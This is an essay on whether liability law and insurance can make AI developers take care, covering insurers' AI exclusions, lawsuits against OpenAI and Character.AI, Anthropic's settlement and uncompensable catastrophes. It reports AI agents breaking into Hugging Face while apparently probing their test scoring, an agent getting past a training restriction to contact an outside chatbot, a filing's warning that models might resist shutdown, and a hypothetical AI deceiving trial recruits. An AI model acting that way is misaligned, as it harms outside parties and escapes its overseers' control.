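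Baker and Griffith argue that this happens because the managers who choose the policy are also the people it protects. Those managers want an insurer that will pay if shareholders sue, as the insurers of Meta's directors did, but won't tell them how to run the company. An insurer that insisted on inspections might lose customers to one that didn't. Baker and Griffith proposed requiring companies to publish what they pay for directors' and officers' insurance, so that investors could see how risky the insurer considered them. An AI developer's board might find a sharp increase in its premium harder to ignore if it were published.

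David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that D&O insurers might refuse to pay in some cases where staff had reported a safety problem internally, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. He was discussing the voluntary agreement on internal controls that several AI companies signed in September 2026. If an insurer refused, an executive who had ignored the report might have to pay damages herself, unless the company could indemnify her. But refusals would also give executives a reason to discourage such reports.

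Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is a closer comparison for AI. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use its disappointing record to argue against relying on insurers to make AI safe. Cyber insurers long relied on questionnaires that revealed little about how well a customer protected its systems, and competition made it hard to demand more. Earlier research by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often restricted what investigators wrote down after a breach, for fear that it would help victims sue. Insurers therefore struggled to learn which precautions worked.

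Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favorable, crediting nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, a login check that requires, say, a code from a phone as well as a password. Both accounts can be right, because an insurer can easily find out whether a company uses such a check but will struggle to judge whether its engineers are good at spotting intruders. AI insurers would have the same difficulty telling a thorough safety test from a superficial one.

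Insurers would also have less experience to learn from. Hackers attack companies every day, but no AI system has yet caused a disaster of the size that worries Trout. An insurer can estimate how often an agent makes a common error by running it through thousands of simulated tasks, and some already price policies this way. If the agent breaks into other systems once in 10,000 tasks, 100,000 trials should reveal about ten break-ins. Simulations can't measure the chance of a catastrophe this directly.

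### Standard policies begin to exclude AI

Writing in late 2025, Trout expected AI developers' existing policies to cover most of their small accidents. The main ones are:

- Technology errors and omissions insurance, for claims that a faulty product or service cost a customer money.
- Commercial general liability insurance, for bodily injury and property damage, which might apply to AI built into a physical product.
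- Cyber insurance, which in unusual cases might apply if an agent made a data breach worse.

Few of these policies mentioned AI, but courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour, so the policies might still have covered losses from AI. However, Trout considered it almost certain that they excluded losses from catastrophes such as war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The policies also capped the insurer's payment on each claim.

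Insurers have since begun to exclude AI by name. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to do so. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation, while a narrower one leaves physical injury covered, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI. Insurers might already dispute the stroke patient's claim because no physical product hurt him, and either the broadest standard exclusion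 or Berkley's would give them a much stronger reason to refuse it.

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, but Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes their use so far as limited. AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions.

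Insurers' main fear is that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400m loss, but not 10,000 claims from one developer's mistake. Charging careful customers less doesn't solve that problem, since a careful hospital and a careless one may use the same model.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls this retreat "regulating by withdrawal". A blanket exclusion removes moral hazard by making the company pay for its own accidents again. But it applies equally to a developer that ran every test and one that ran none, so the insurer doesn't reward the careful one. If the company can't afford the damages, its victims also lose the insurance money that would have compensated them.

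### When a developer insures itself

The largest developers already bear most of their own risk. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, sells a policy that covers AI errors up to $50m, according to Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the paper that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anybody sold it. Anthropic warned investors before its listing that its insurance might be insufficient and that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it against a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

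Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of the $1.5bn it agreed to pay authors for allegedly training its models on pirated books, so the company has had to pay part of the claim itself, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic paid $300m in 2025 and recorded the other $1.2bn as a liability in June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. That liability is for this settlement, not a reserve for future accidents. The full settlement equals about 1% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held that September.

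The Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported that OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, though one of the article's sources said the true figure was much lower. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. It told the newspaper that it had insurance but no captive, and was considering other arrangements as it grew.

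Small policies barely weaken a developer's incentive to take care. If an insurer covers $50m of a $1bn harm, the developer still pays $950m, so testing saves it $38m in expected damages and remains worthwhile. But the insurer has little incentive to intervene, because the same tests save it only $2m in expected claims, so it won't spend much on checking whether the developer ran them.

Self-insurance therefore preserves the company's incentive as long as the company can pay, but provides no outside judgment of the danger. This matters most when the founder underestimates the danger. An independent insurer might charge for the true risk, whereas a company that covers its own losses pays no premium. A captive insurer could charge the product division $50m to cover an untested agent and $10m to cover a tested one, so skipping the tests would cost the division $40m. But the founder's company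 would control the captive, and might set its prices by his estimate of the risk.

### The case for a narrow mandate

Trout wants the law to require insurance for catastrophes in which developers harm people other than their customers. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, stands to gain from such a law, although it didn't fund his research. He argues that customers already punish a developer whose product fails them, and that companies learn quickly from small, frequent accidents. Companies have the least reason to prevent rare disasters that hurt strangers, and their leaders are most likely to underestimate them. An insurer has to plan for rare disasters. European rules, for example, require it to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

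One insurer covering the whole industry would also gain more from safety research than any single developer does. A post for the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes her house fire-resistant gets no reward for protecting her neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. Similarly, a developer that finds a way to stop AI agents from hacking may have to share the benefit with its rivals, but an insurer that covers them all would face fewer claims from each.

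Trout would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters and have a reason to insist on precautions. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer that it alone owned. He thinks a broad mandate covering routine accidents would be worse if many insurers could compete for the business, since they could win customers by charging and checking too little.

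American nuclear operators formed a mutual of this kind after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it bases its premiums partly on safety inspections by the industry's own institute. But nuclear operators seldom race each other to release a new reactor. AI developers in a mutual might refuse to show their rivals unreleased models, or agree to keep one another's standards low. Trout also puts the practical limit of commercial insurance at about $20bn for one company. The strongest objection is still the one from cyber insurance. If the insurer can't tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, it will charge both the same, and the mandate will add moral hazard without making anyone more careful.

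Insurers also have little reason to demand precautions from a developer that is unlikely to owe damages, because they are unlikely to have to pay any. A comment in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) criticised Californian policy advisers for suggesting that insurance could make AI companies bear their costs without liability. The law California passed that September didn't make developers liable for the harm their models cause.

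No legislature appears to have adopted anything like Trout's mandate in 2026. In October, Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* described the competing AI bills in Congress as unlikely to advance soon and frontier developers' liability as unresolved. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require large developers to test their models and submit to regular outside reviews. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists no duty to buy insurance among the bill's requirements. The outside reviewers would do some of an insurer's work, but they wouldn't have to pay the victims of a danger they missed.

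## What have lawsuits changed at AI companies?

Courts, like insurers, have had little time to influence AI developers. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ordered an AI developer to pay damages over a death. Yet developers have barred teenagers from some products, added parental controls and paused training runs, in several cases within weeks of a lawsuit. The timing alone is weak evidence that the lawsuits caused these changes, because the events that lead to a lawsuit also alarm regulators, customers and staff.

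Most of the suits over harm from chatbots target OpenAI or Character Technologies, a smaller company whose app lets users talk to invented characters.

| Case | Defendants | Main claims | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (October 2024) | The company, its two founders, Google | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death | Settled on secret terms |
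| *Raine v. OpenAI* (August 2025) and at least 11 coordinated cases | OpenAI, Sam Altman | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence | No known ruling on the merits |
| Florida's suit (June 2026) | OpenAI, Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence, defective design, public nuisance | Back in state court, with an injunction requested |
| Suits by eight other states (October 2026) | OpenAI | Misleading claims about safety, misuse of children's data, public nuisance | Recently filed |
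| Tumbler Ridge suits (2026) | OpenAI, Altman | Negligent failure to alert the police | OpenAI disputes that it had a duty to warn |

### Character.AI's teenage users

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024, after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. She sued that October. The app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left for Google two months earlier and had already made money from the deal that took them there, which was reportedly worth $2.7bn.

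In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the founders from the case. According to Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, the judge held that the court had jurisdiction over them because they were personally involved in the product. Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for other developers. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. The terms of the later settlement are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the founders paid anything.

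Character.AI announced new safety features on the day Garcia sued, including a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. It was probably already working on them, perhaps because it expected the suit. In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. The biggest change came in October 2025, when it said it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Its chief executive said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users.

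By then the company was under pressure from several sources. More families had sued in September. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered Character, OpenAI and five other companies to explain how their chatbots affected children. California had passed a law on companion chatbots, and the day before Character's announcement, senators had introduced a bill to ban them for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons, and didn't mention the lawsuits. The omission doesn't show that the suits had no effect, since a company being sued has little to gain by saying that they made it safer.

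### What OpenAI changed, and when

Adam Raine, 16, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August and published conversations in which, they said, ChatGPT had validated his most destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames Adam's misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

OpenAI made some of its changes before the suit and others afterwards:

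| Date | Change to ChatGPT | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Withdrew an update that flattered users excessively | Users had complained publicly |
| Early August 2025 | Added reminders to take a break | Newspapers had described users becoming delusional |
| Late September 2025 | Launched parental controls | The Raines had sued, the FTC had opened its inquiry and the Senate had held a hearing |
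| January 2026 | Began estimating users' ages | Seven more claimants had sued in California, and 42 attorneys general had written to AI companies |
| February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o, the model Adam had used | A Californian court had coordinated 12 suits |

The parental controls are the best evidence that the Raines' suit made a difference. OpenAI announced plans for them on the day the parents sued and launched them 34 days later, and they resembled what the parents had asked the court to order. But the suit may have mattered mainly because it publicised Adam's conversations. His parents already had them, so readers could see how ChatGPT had behaved long before OpenAI had to hand over any documents. By contrast, Brooke Melton's parents needed a lawsuit and a hired engineer to find out what was wrong with her car.

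Publicity can also change a company's behavior without a private lawsuit. In August 2025 Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers. Two weeks earlier, Reuters had published internal Meta guidelines that allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and a senator had opened an inquiry.

Customers wanted less flattery from OpenAI's models in April 2025, but when the company replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that August, so many users protested that it restored the old one for paying subscribers within days. The claimants in California say that GPT-4o's agreeable, humanlike manner made users dependent on it. Other customers were willing to pay for the feature that allegedly caused this harm, so reputational pressure alone could have led OpenAI to keep it. When OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, it said that only about 0.1% of its users still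 chose the model each day, so retiring it cost the company little.

The effects of private suits and official pressure are also hard to separate because officials use the same cases. In their December 2025 letter, the attorneys general cited at least six deaths, including two teenage suicides and a murder-suicide, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. They asked for more testing and better protection for children. Even families who lose in court may have given officials the examples they needed to act.

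American courts generally don't let claimants use a later improvement to prove that a defendant was careless, because allowing it would discourage improvements. But California's courts don't apply this rule to strict product liability claims, and the suits against OpenAI include claims that ChatGPT's design was defective. A new safeguard could therefore be used as evidence that the old version was defective. OpenAI introduced parental controls anyway, perhaps because it expected to lose more by doing nothing.

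### Twelve suits in one proceeding

In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the judge coordinated 12 suits, including the Raines', as proceeding No. 5431. The original request covered eight of them. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The other three claimants say ChatGPT harmed them psychologically. Four of the families also allege that OpenAI broke a California criminal law against encouraging suicide, a violation that would help them prove negligence.

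Coordinating the lawsuits reduces the burden on the company. In the earlier example, each suit took up 40 days of a chief executive's time. Twelve separate suits would take 480 days, but if the claimants shared one set of depositions, the total might be little more than 40. OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. The judge also suspended all 12 cases until a new judge took over, and barred the parties from filing motions about discovery in the meantime. This lengthened the families' wait for a trial.

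Other suits are outside this proceeding. One of the 12 cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. The son's estate is suing OpenAI and Altman separately in federal court, and in April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss that suit as a duplicate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are also suing in federal court. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss their claims. If several courts let their cases proceed, Altman may still have to testify more than once.

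OpenAI might still win much of this litigation. It describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", and if the court agreed, the product-liability claims would fail. It may also argue that free-speech law protects what ChatGPT writes. Claims without a physical injury are even weaker in some states. In December 2025, according to Mondaq, a federal court in New York dismissed product-liability claims over gambling addiction because state law required a physical injury. If other courts took that approach, a developer could owe damages for a suicide but not for months of delusion without physical injury.

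### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, after officials had reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of the university shooting. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction that, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent approval, offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida or letting the chatbot present itself as having feelings. No ruling had emerged by late October, when Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reviewed the state's campaign.

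These orders would affect OpenAI far more than a typical damages award. But even if Florida wins, its court may have little power over what OpenAI develops outside the state.

OpenAI changed its product after the Raines sued, but a teenager who doesn't want the new protection can avoid much of it. Florida argues that the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification and that parents can't monitor their children's conversations. OpenAI points to its parental controls and other age-specific protections. Those controls let a parent limit when a child can use ChatGPT and may alert the parent if the child seems to be in serious distress, but they don't let the parent read the conversations, and the child has to agree to link accounts.

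*Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Tom's Hardware) describes how the state used OpenAI's own safety warnings in its motion. The state quoted Paul Christiano, a new board member, who saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI very soon and thought OpenAI wasn't on track to reduce that risk enough. It also quoted Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who had called for broader interventions, and Altman's remarks to the UN Security Council. Liability may therefore discourage executives from talking about dangers as well as from looking for them.

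Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly argue that OpenAI called its products safe when it had reason to know they weren't. They also object to how it collects children's data, and Iowa has a separate claim about its testing of autonomous agents. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), the states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values.

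Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its protections. OpenAI hasn't announced any change clearly traceable to these suits. Meta's settlement over its social media platforms suggests that states can obtain a lot once a trial has begun.

### A warning that never reached the police

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content, but hadn't told the police because it didn't consider the danger imminent and credible. The attacker had since opened a second account. The province, a school district and private claimants are now suing OpenAI and Altman in California.

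OpenAI changed its policy well before the Canadian shooting suits could produce a verdict. Canadian regulators demanded in February that it handle threats differently, and the company agreed to new policies on working with Canadian police, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reported that the company's lawyers were still arguing in November that it didn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn. A government could make it hard for OpenAI to keep doing business in Canada, while the victims had to convince a court that the company owed them anything.

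The victims were strangers to OpenAI, so its customers had little reason to leave, like the customers of the polluters that Karpoff and his co-authors studied. A government, rather than customers, put pressure on OpenAI, though one case can't establish a pattern.

The lawsuits have added some public exposure. On 3 December a federal judge refused to keep most of the attacker's ChatGPT conversations secret, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She let OpenAI conceal instructions for making weapons and one person's name, but required the rest of the complaints to go on the public record by 8 December. Readers may soon be able to judge whether OpenAI should have called the police.

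The claim gives developers another reason not to monitor users' accounts, since OpenAI is vulnerable partly because it checked the account and found something alarming. A duty to monitor with reasonable care would remove that reason, but companies would then read more of their users' private conversations.

### The $1.5bn paid for pirated books

A copyright case gives the clearest sign that fear of liability changed an AI developer's conduct in advance. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, filed in August 2024, authors alleged that the company had copied their books without permission. Copyright infringement resembles a tort, but a court can award damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, regardless of what the author lost.

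In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought, but could not keep a permanent library of pirated ones. The claim over the pirated copies covered about 482,000 works, so a jury could have awarded from about $360m to $72bn. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5bn, or roughly $3,000 a work. The settlement, which covered only past conduct, required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but the company kept its models and could go on training on books it bought.

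According to Alsup's order, Anthropic had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024, six months before the authors sued, it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to find another source. It then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, which it scanned. Authors had sued OpenAI and Meta the year before, and those suits may have influenced Anthropic.

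Book piracy was easier to deter than most accidents. Buying the books was an obvious and cheap precaution, and the pirated files were hard to explain away. If buying and scanning a book costs $20, it is cheaper than piracy when the chance of later paying $3,000 is above about 0.7%. A developer deciding how much to test an agent has no comparable figures. Even with book piracy, the threat of liability only partly worked, because Anthropic kept the pirated copies it already had.

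The payment itself soon became small for the company:

| Anthropic's revenue | Time to take in $1.5bn |
|---|---|
| About $5bn a year (August 2025) | 3.6 months |
| $16.3bn in the first half of 2026 | 17 days |
| $16.8bn in the third quarter of 2026 | 8 days |

The first figure is Anthropic's own estimate of its annual rate at the time. The second comes from the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The third comes from the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which credits Bloomberg. Investors didn't seem frightened either. Anthropic announced in the week of the settlement that it had raised $13bn.

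According to Alsup's order, the co-founder Benjamin Mann had downloaded many of the pirated books, but the authors sued only the company. In January 2026 music publishers sued Anthropic, Mann and Dario Amodei, accusing the company of pirating songs. The two men may not have to pay, but being named may make them testify about decisions they no longer had to answer for once the company paid to settle the authors' case.

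### What the Musk trial exposed

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI tested the effect of exposure better than the effect of damages. He accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable mission by turning it into a business, and he wanted Altman removed. After a three-week trial in May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Atkins (2026) noted in Law360 that the verdict was advisory.

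Musk lost his lawsuit, but the trial made a lot of information public. An Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV describes emails, diary entries and embarrassing text messages shown to the jury. Two former directors testified about concerns over Altman's truthfulness, which had contributed to his brief removal in 2023. Altman and other leaders had to answer questions in court, which Meta's directors mostly avoided by settling.

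Measurable consequences of the trial are hard to find. OpenAI was valued at $852bn when it ended, and in October the company was still preparing to sell shares to the public, with Altman still its chief executive. Because OpenAI had no public share price, nobody can repeat the calculation Karpoff and his colleagues made for fraud. A law professor told the Associated Press that the "dirty laundry" might have effects that nobody could anticipate, which is possible but can't be tested.

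There are reasons to expect the trial to have little effect. Much of the criticism of Altman was already familiar because the board had publicly removed him in 2023. The testimony was about his honesty and the company's structure, and it gave customers little new information about whether ChatGPT was safe. The accuser also owned a rival company. In Shapira's terms, the trial revealed and spread information but may have done less to convince customers that OpenAI had a lasting fault that affected them.

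The trial also shows that executives' exposure to public scrutiny depends only loosely on legal fault. OpenAI won, but its leaders still spent weeks under scrutiny. Better safety tests would not have spared Altman any of this, so a chief executive might conclude that she should write fewer candid messages.

### Warnings to investors

Liability gives a company that sells shares to the public a reason to be candid. If its registration document contains an important falsehood or omission, investors can recover losses without proving that the company was careless. Directors and the executives who sign the document can also be personally liable unless they show that they investigated properly.

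Anthropic's IPO filing of 26 October 2026 has 335 pages, 93 of which describe risks. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that its models might resist being shut down and that it could be sued for harm they cause. It also said that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and put safeguards in place, which is close to the problem in the hospital case.

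An expert on share offerings told CBS that long lists of risks are normal in such filings. These lists protect a company from investors who later say nobody warned them, but they don't necessarily make it act more carefully. thezvi argues that Anthropic still played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also notes Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to improve its own models. The threat of liability seems to have made Anthropic describe the race in detail without giving it a reason to leave the race.

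### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was much like what the agent in the hospital case did, but the target was a real company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was being scored.

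| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 20 September | Another agent gets past a restriction during training and contacts an outside chatbot |
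| 25 September | OpenAI says it has paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Florida asks for its injunction |

The dates up to August come from OpenAI's own accounts. Tom's Hardware describes the second pause, which OpenAI announced three days before Florida filed its motion. The motion therefore can't have caused the pause, although Florida's original suit was already under way.

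More than a dozen state attorneys general also asked OpenAI to keep documents about the attack, Axios reported. Such a request is easy to obey, but the company learns from it that officials may want the documents for a case about consumer protection, privacy or computer crime. When OpenAI stopped training, no court had ordered it to pay anyone for the break-in.

Liability may still have mattered. After July, OpenAI couldn't claim that another break-in was unforeseeable. If it had carried on as before and its agents had damaged a hospital, a jury could have treated the decision to continue as reckless and awarded punitive damages. That risk alone might lead a company to pause before anyone sues.

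But security gave OpenAI a more direct reason to act. Agents that can escape from a training system may also damage the company's own computers or spoil its experiments. OpenAI acted on 20 July, the day it identified its agents, long before a private suit could have made progress. It stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong, but on 1 October it began rolling out Dots, a new system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT. A company worried mainly about damages might have been more inclined to restrict the products customers were already using, since those had led to the suits it faced.

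Staff and board members probably mattered too. Pachocki and Christiano spoke publicly about the danger in September. Someone in Pachocki's position can argue against a training run before it starts, while the stroke patient's lawyers get involved only years later. Business customers also had reason to worry, since an agent that breaks into Hugging Face might break into one of their suppliers, but there is no public evidence that any large customer made OpenAI pause.

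Competition limited what OpenAI was willing to promise, and the company wanted policies that covered the whole industry. It accepted a temporary pause in training but kept control of when to resume, saying it would do so when it was confident in additional safeguards. Florida wanted someone independent to make that decision.

The attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep documents that may include its leaders' messages about the pauses. If a suit over the attack reaches discovery, those messages could show whether the leaders were thinking about lawsuits when they stopped the training.

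## Can liability deter harms larger than a company can pay?

A large AI developer could pay every award and settlement in the AI lawsuits so far, but it couldn't pay for some of the disasters that AI companies warn about, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon or an AI system escaping human control. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) describes how a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it.

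### The part of the harm a company can ignore

Suppose a developer worth $400bn is about to release an agent that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $2tn disaster. The expected harm is $2bn, but the company can't lose more than $400bn, so its own expected loss is at most $400m. If better containment would remove the danger for $1bn, adding it would on average save society $1bn but lose the company at least $600m. The company therefore has no financial reason to add it.

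Once a disaster is large enough to ruin the company, liability also gives its owners no reason to make it smaller. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1tn that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cause $1tn of damage with the first release and $5tn with the second, but the second is more profitable if nothing goes wrong. Under strict liability the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release.

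Limited assets can also make precautions slightly cheaper for a company's owners. As the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990, if the company goes bankrupt, its victims could otherwise have collected the money it spent on precautions. But Trout notes that this hardly matters for rare disasters. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of bankruptcy, a dollar of precautions still costs the owners 99.9 cents.

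A company that has already caused a ruinous harm may become more reckless while it waits for the judgment. Suppose the $400bn developer expects to owe $500bn. If it carries on cautiously, its shareholders will get nothing. If it rushes out a riskier model that has a 10% chance of adding $300bn to its value, they have a 10% chance of keeping $200bn, and other people will suffer the harm from any second disaster. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan fears that an AI developer in financial distress would gamble this way by racing even faster towards superhuman AI.

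In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe might still leave no working courts. He adds that a disaster that killed a million people could bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10m, so by their measure a million deaths would be a loss of over $10tn.

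### How much the largest developers could pay

In 2025, Trout asked whether AI developers could pay a $20bn judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought it would bankrupt many smaller start-ups. By September 2026, Anthropic's cash and short-term investments alone were more than six times the $20bn.

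He concluded, to his own surprise, that inability to pay wasn't the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if a law made OpenAI and xAI keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash in case of a major accident.

That conclusion applies only to losses that insurers could cover. A $2tn harm is a hundred times Trout's figure and exceeds the roughly $1.1tn of surplus capital that he reports for all American property and casualty insurers together. A developer's market value also overstates what victims could collect after a disaster, because much of that value is expected profit. Trout notes that a start-up's main assets are its algorithms and its staff, who can leave for a rival.

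The owners would lose their $400bn even if the victims recovered very little, so they would still have some reason to be careful. But if customers and regulators would destroy the company after such a disaster anyway, the threat of damages gives the owners almost no extra reason.

Evidence from other industries suggests that companies respond to the limit on what they can lose. Judson Boomhower (2019), whose research Trout cites, studied oil and gas producers in Texas after the state made them post a bond or an equivalent guarantee. Some producers, mainly small firms with poor environmental records, left the industry, and environmental damage fell.

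### Punitive damages for a disaster that didn't happen

Since no court could collect enough damages after the disaster, Weil wants courts to collect beforehand, in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. When it can't recruit enough people honestly, it manipulates others into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The company can afford to compensate them. But the case shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system of that kind might cause far more harm.

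In simplified form, his remedy has four steps:

1. A victim proves an ordinary injury and wins compensation.
2. The court decides whether the incident shows that the developer also risked a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.
3. It estimates the part of that disaster's cost that the company couldn't pay, and how many smaller incidents to expect for each disaster.
4. It divides the unpayable cost by the number of incidents and adds the result to the victim's compensation.

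In the $2tn example, the company can't pay $1.6tn of the harm. Suppose the agent also has a 20% chance of breaking into a hospital and doing $10m of harm to a patient. That makes 200 break-ins for each disaster, so the punitive damages after a break-in are $1.6tn divided by 200, or $8bn. If containment would prevent both the disaster and the break-in, the company's expected costs are:

| | Release now | Add containment |
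|---|---|---|
| Containment | $0 | $1,000m |
| The company's own loss in a disaster | $400m | $0 |
| Compensation for the patient | $2m | $0 |
| Punitive damages | $1,600m | $0 |
| Total | $2,002m | $1,000m |

Releasing now would cost the company $402m without the punitive damages, so it wouldn't add the containment. The punitive damages make containment about $1bn cheaper than releasing now. That saving is large enough to influence even a manager who will never pay damages herself. If she owns 0.1% of the company, her share is about $1m, twice the $500,000 launch bonus in the earlier example.

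### What a court would have to do

American courts couldn't award those damages under current law unless the developer had been malicious or reckless. A legislature could change that rule, but the Constitution limits the amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected $145m in punitive damages on top of $1m in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The $8bn award is 800 times the patient's compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a company for injuries to people outside the case. A developer would surely argue that this rule also covers people it never injured.

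Trout has suggested charging developers a premium for the same risk instead. The government already bears the cost of disasters that nobody can insure, so it could make developers pay for that protection based on the danger each creates. The premium would work like a tax on risk, and the government could collect it before anyone is hurt.

Weil's remedy, by contrast, depends on small incidents happening first, and often. He calls them warning shots. The fewer there are, the more each one has to cost:

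| Warning incidents expected for each $2tn disaster | Punitive damages for each incident |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.6bn |
| 200 | $8bn |
| 10 | $160bn |
| 2 | $800bn, twice what the company is worth |

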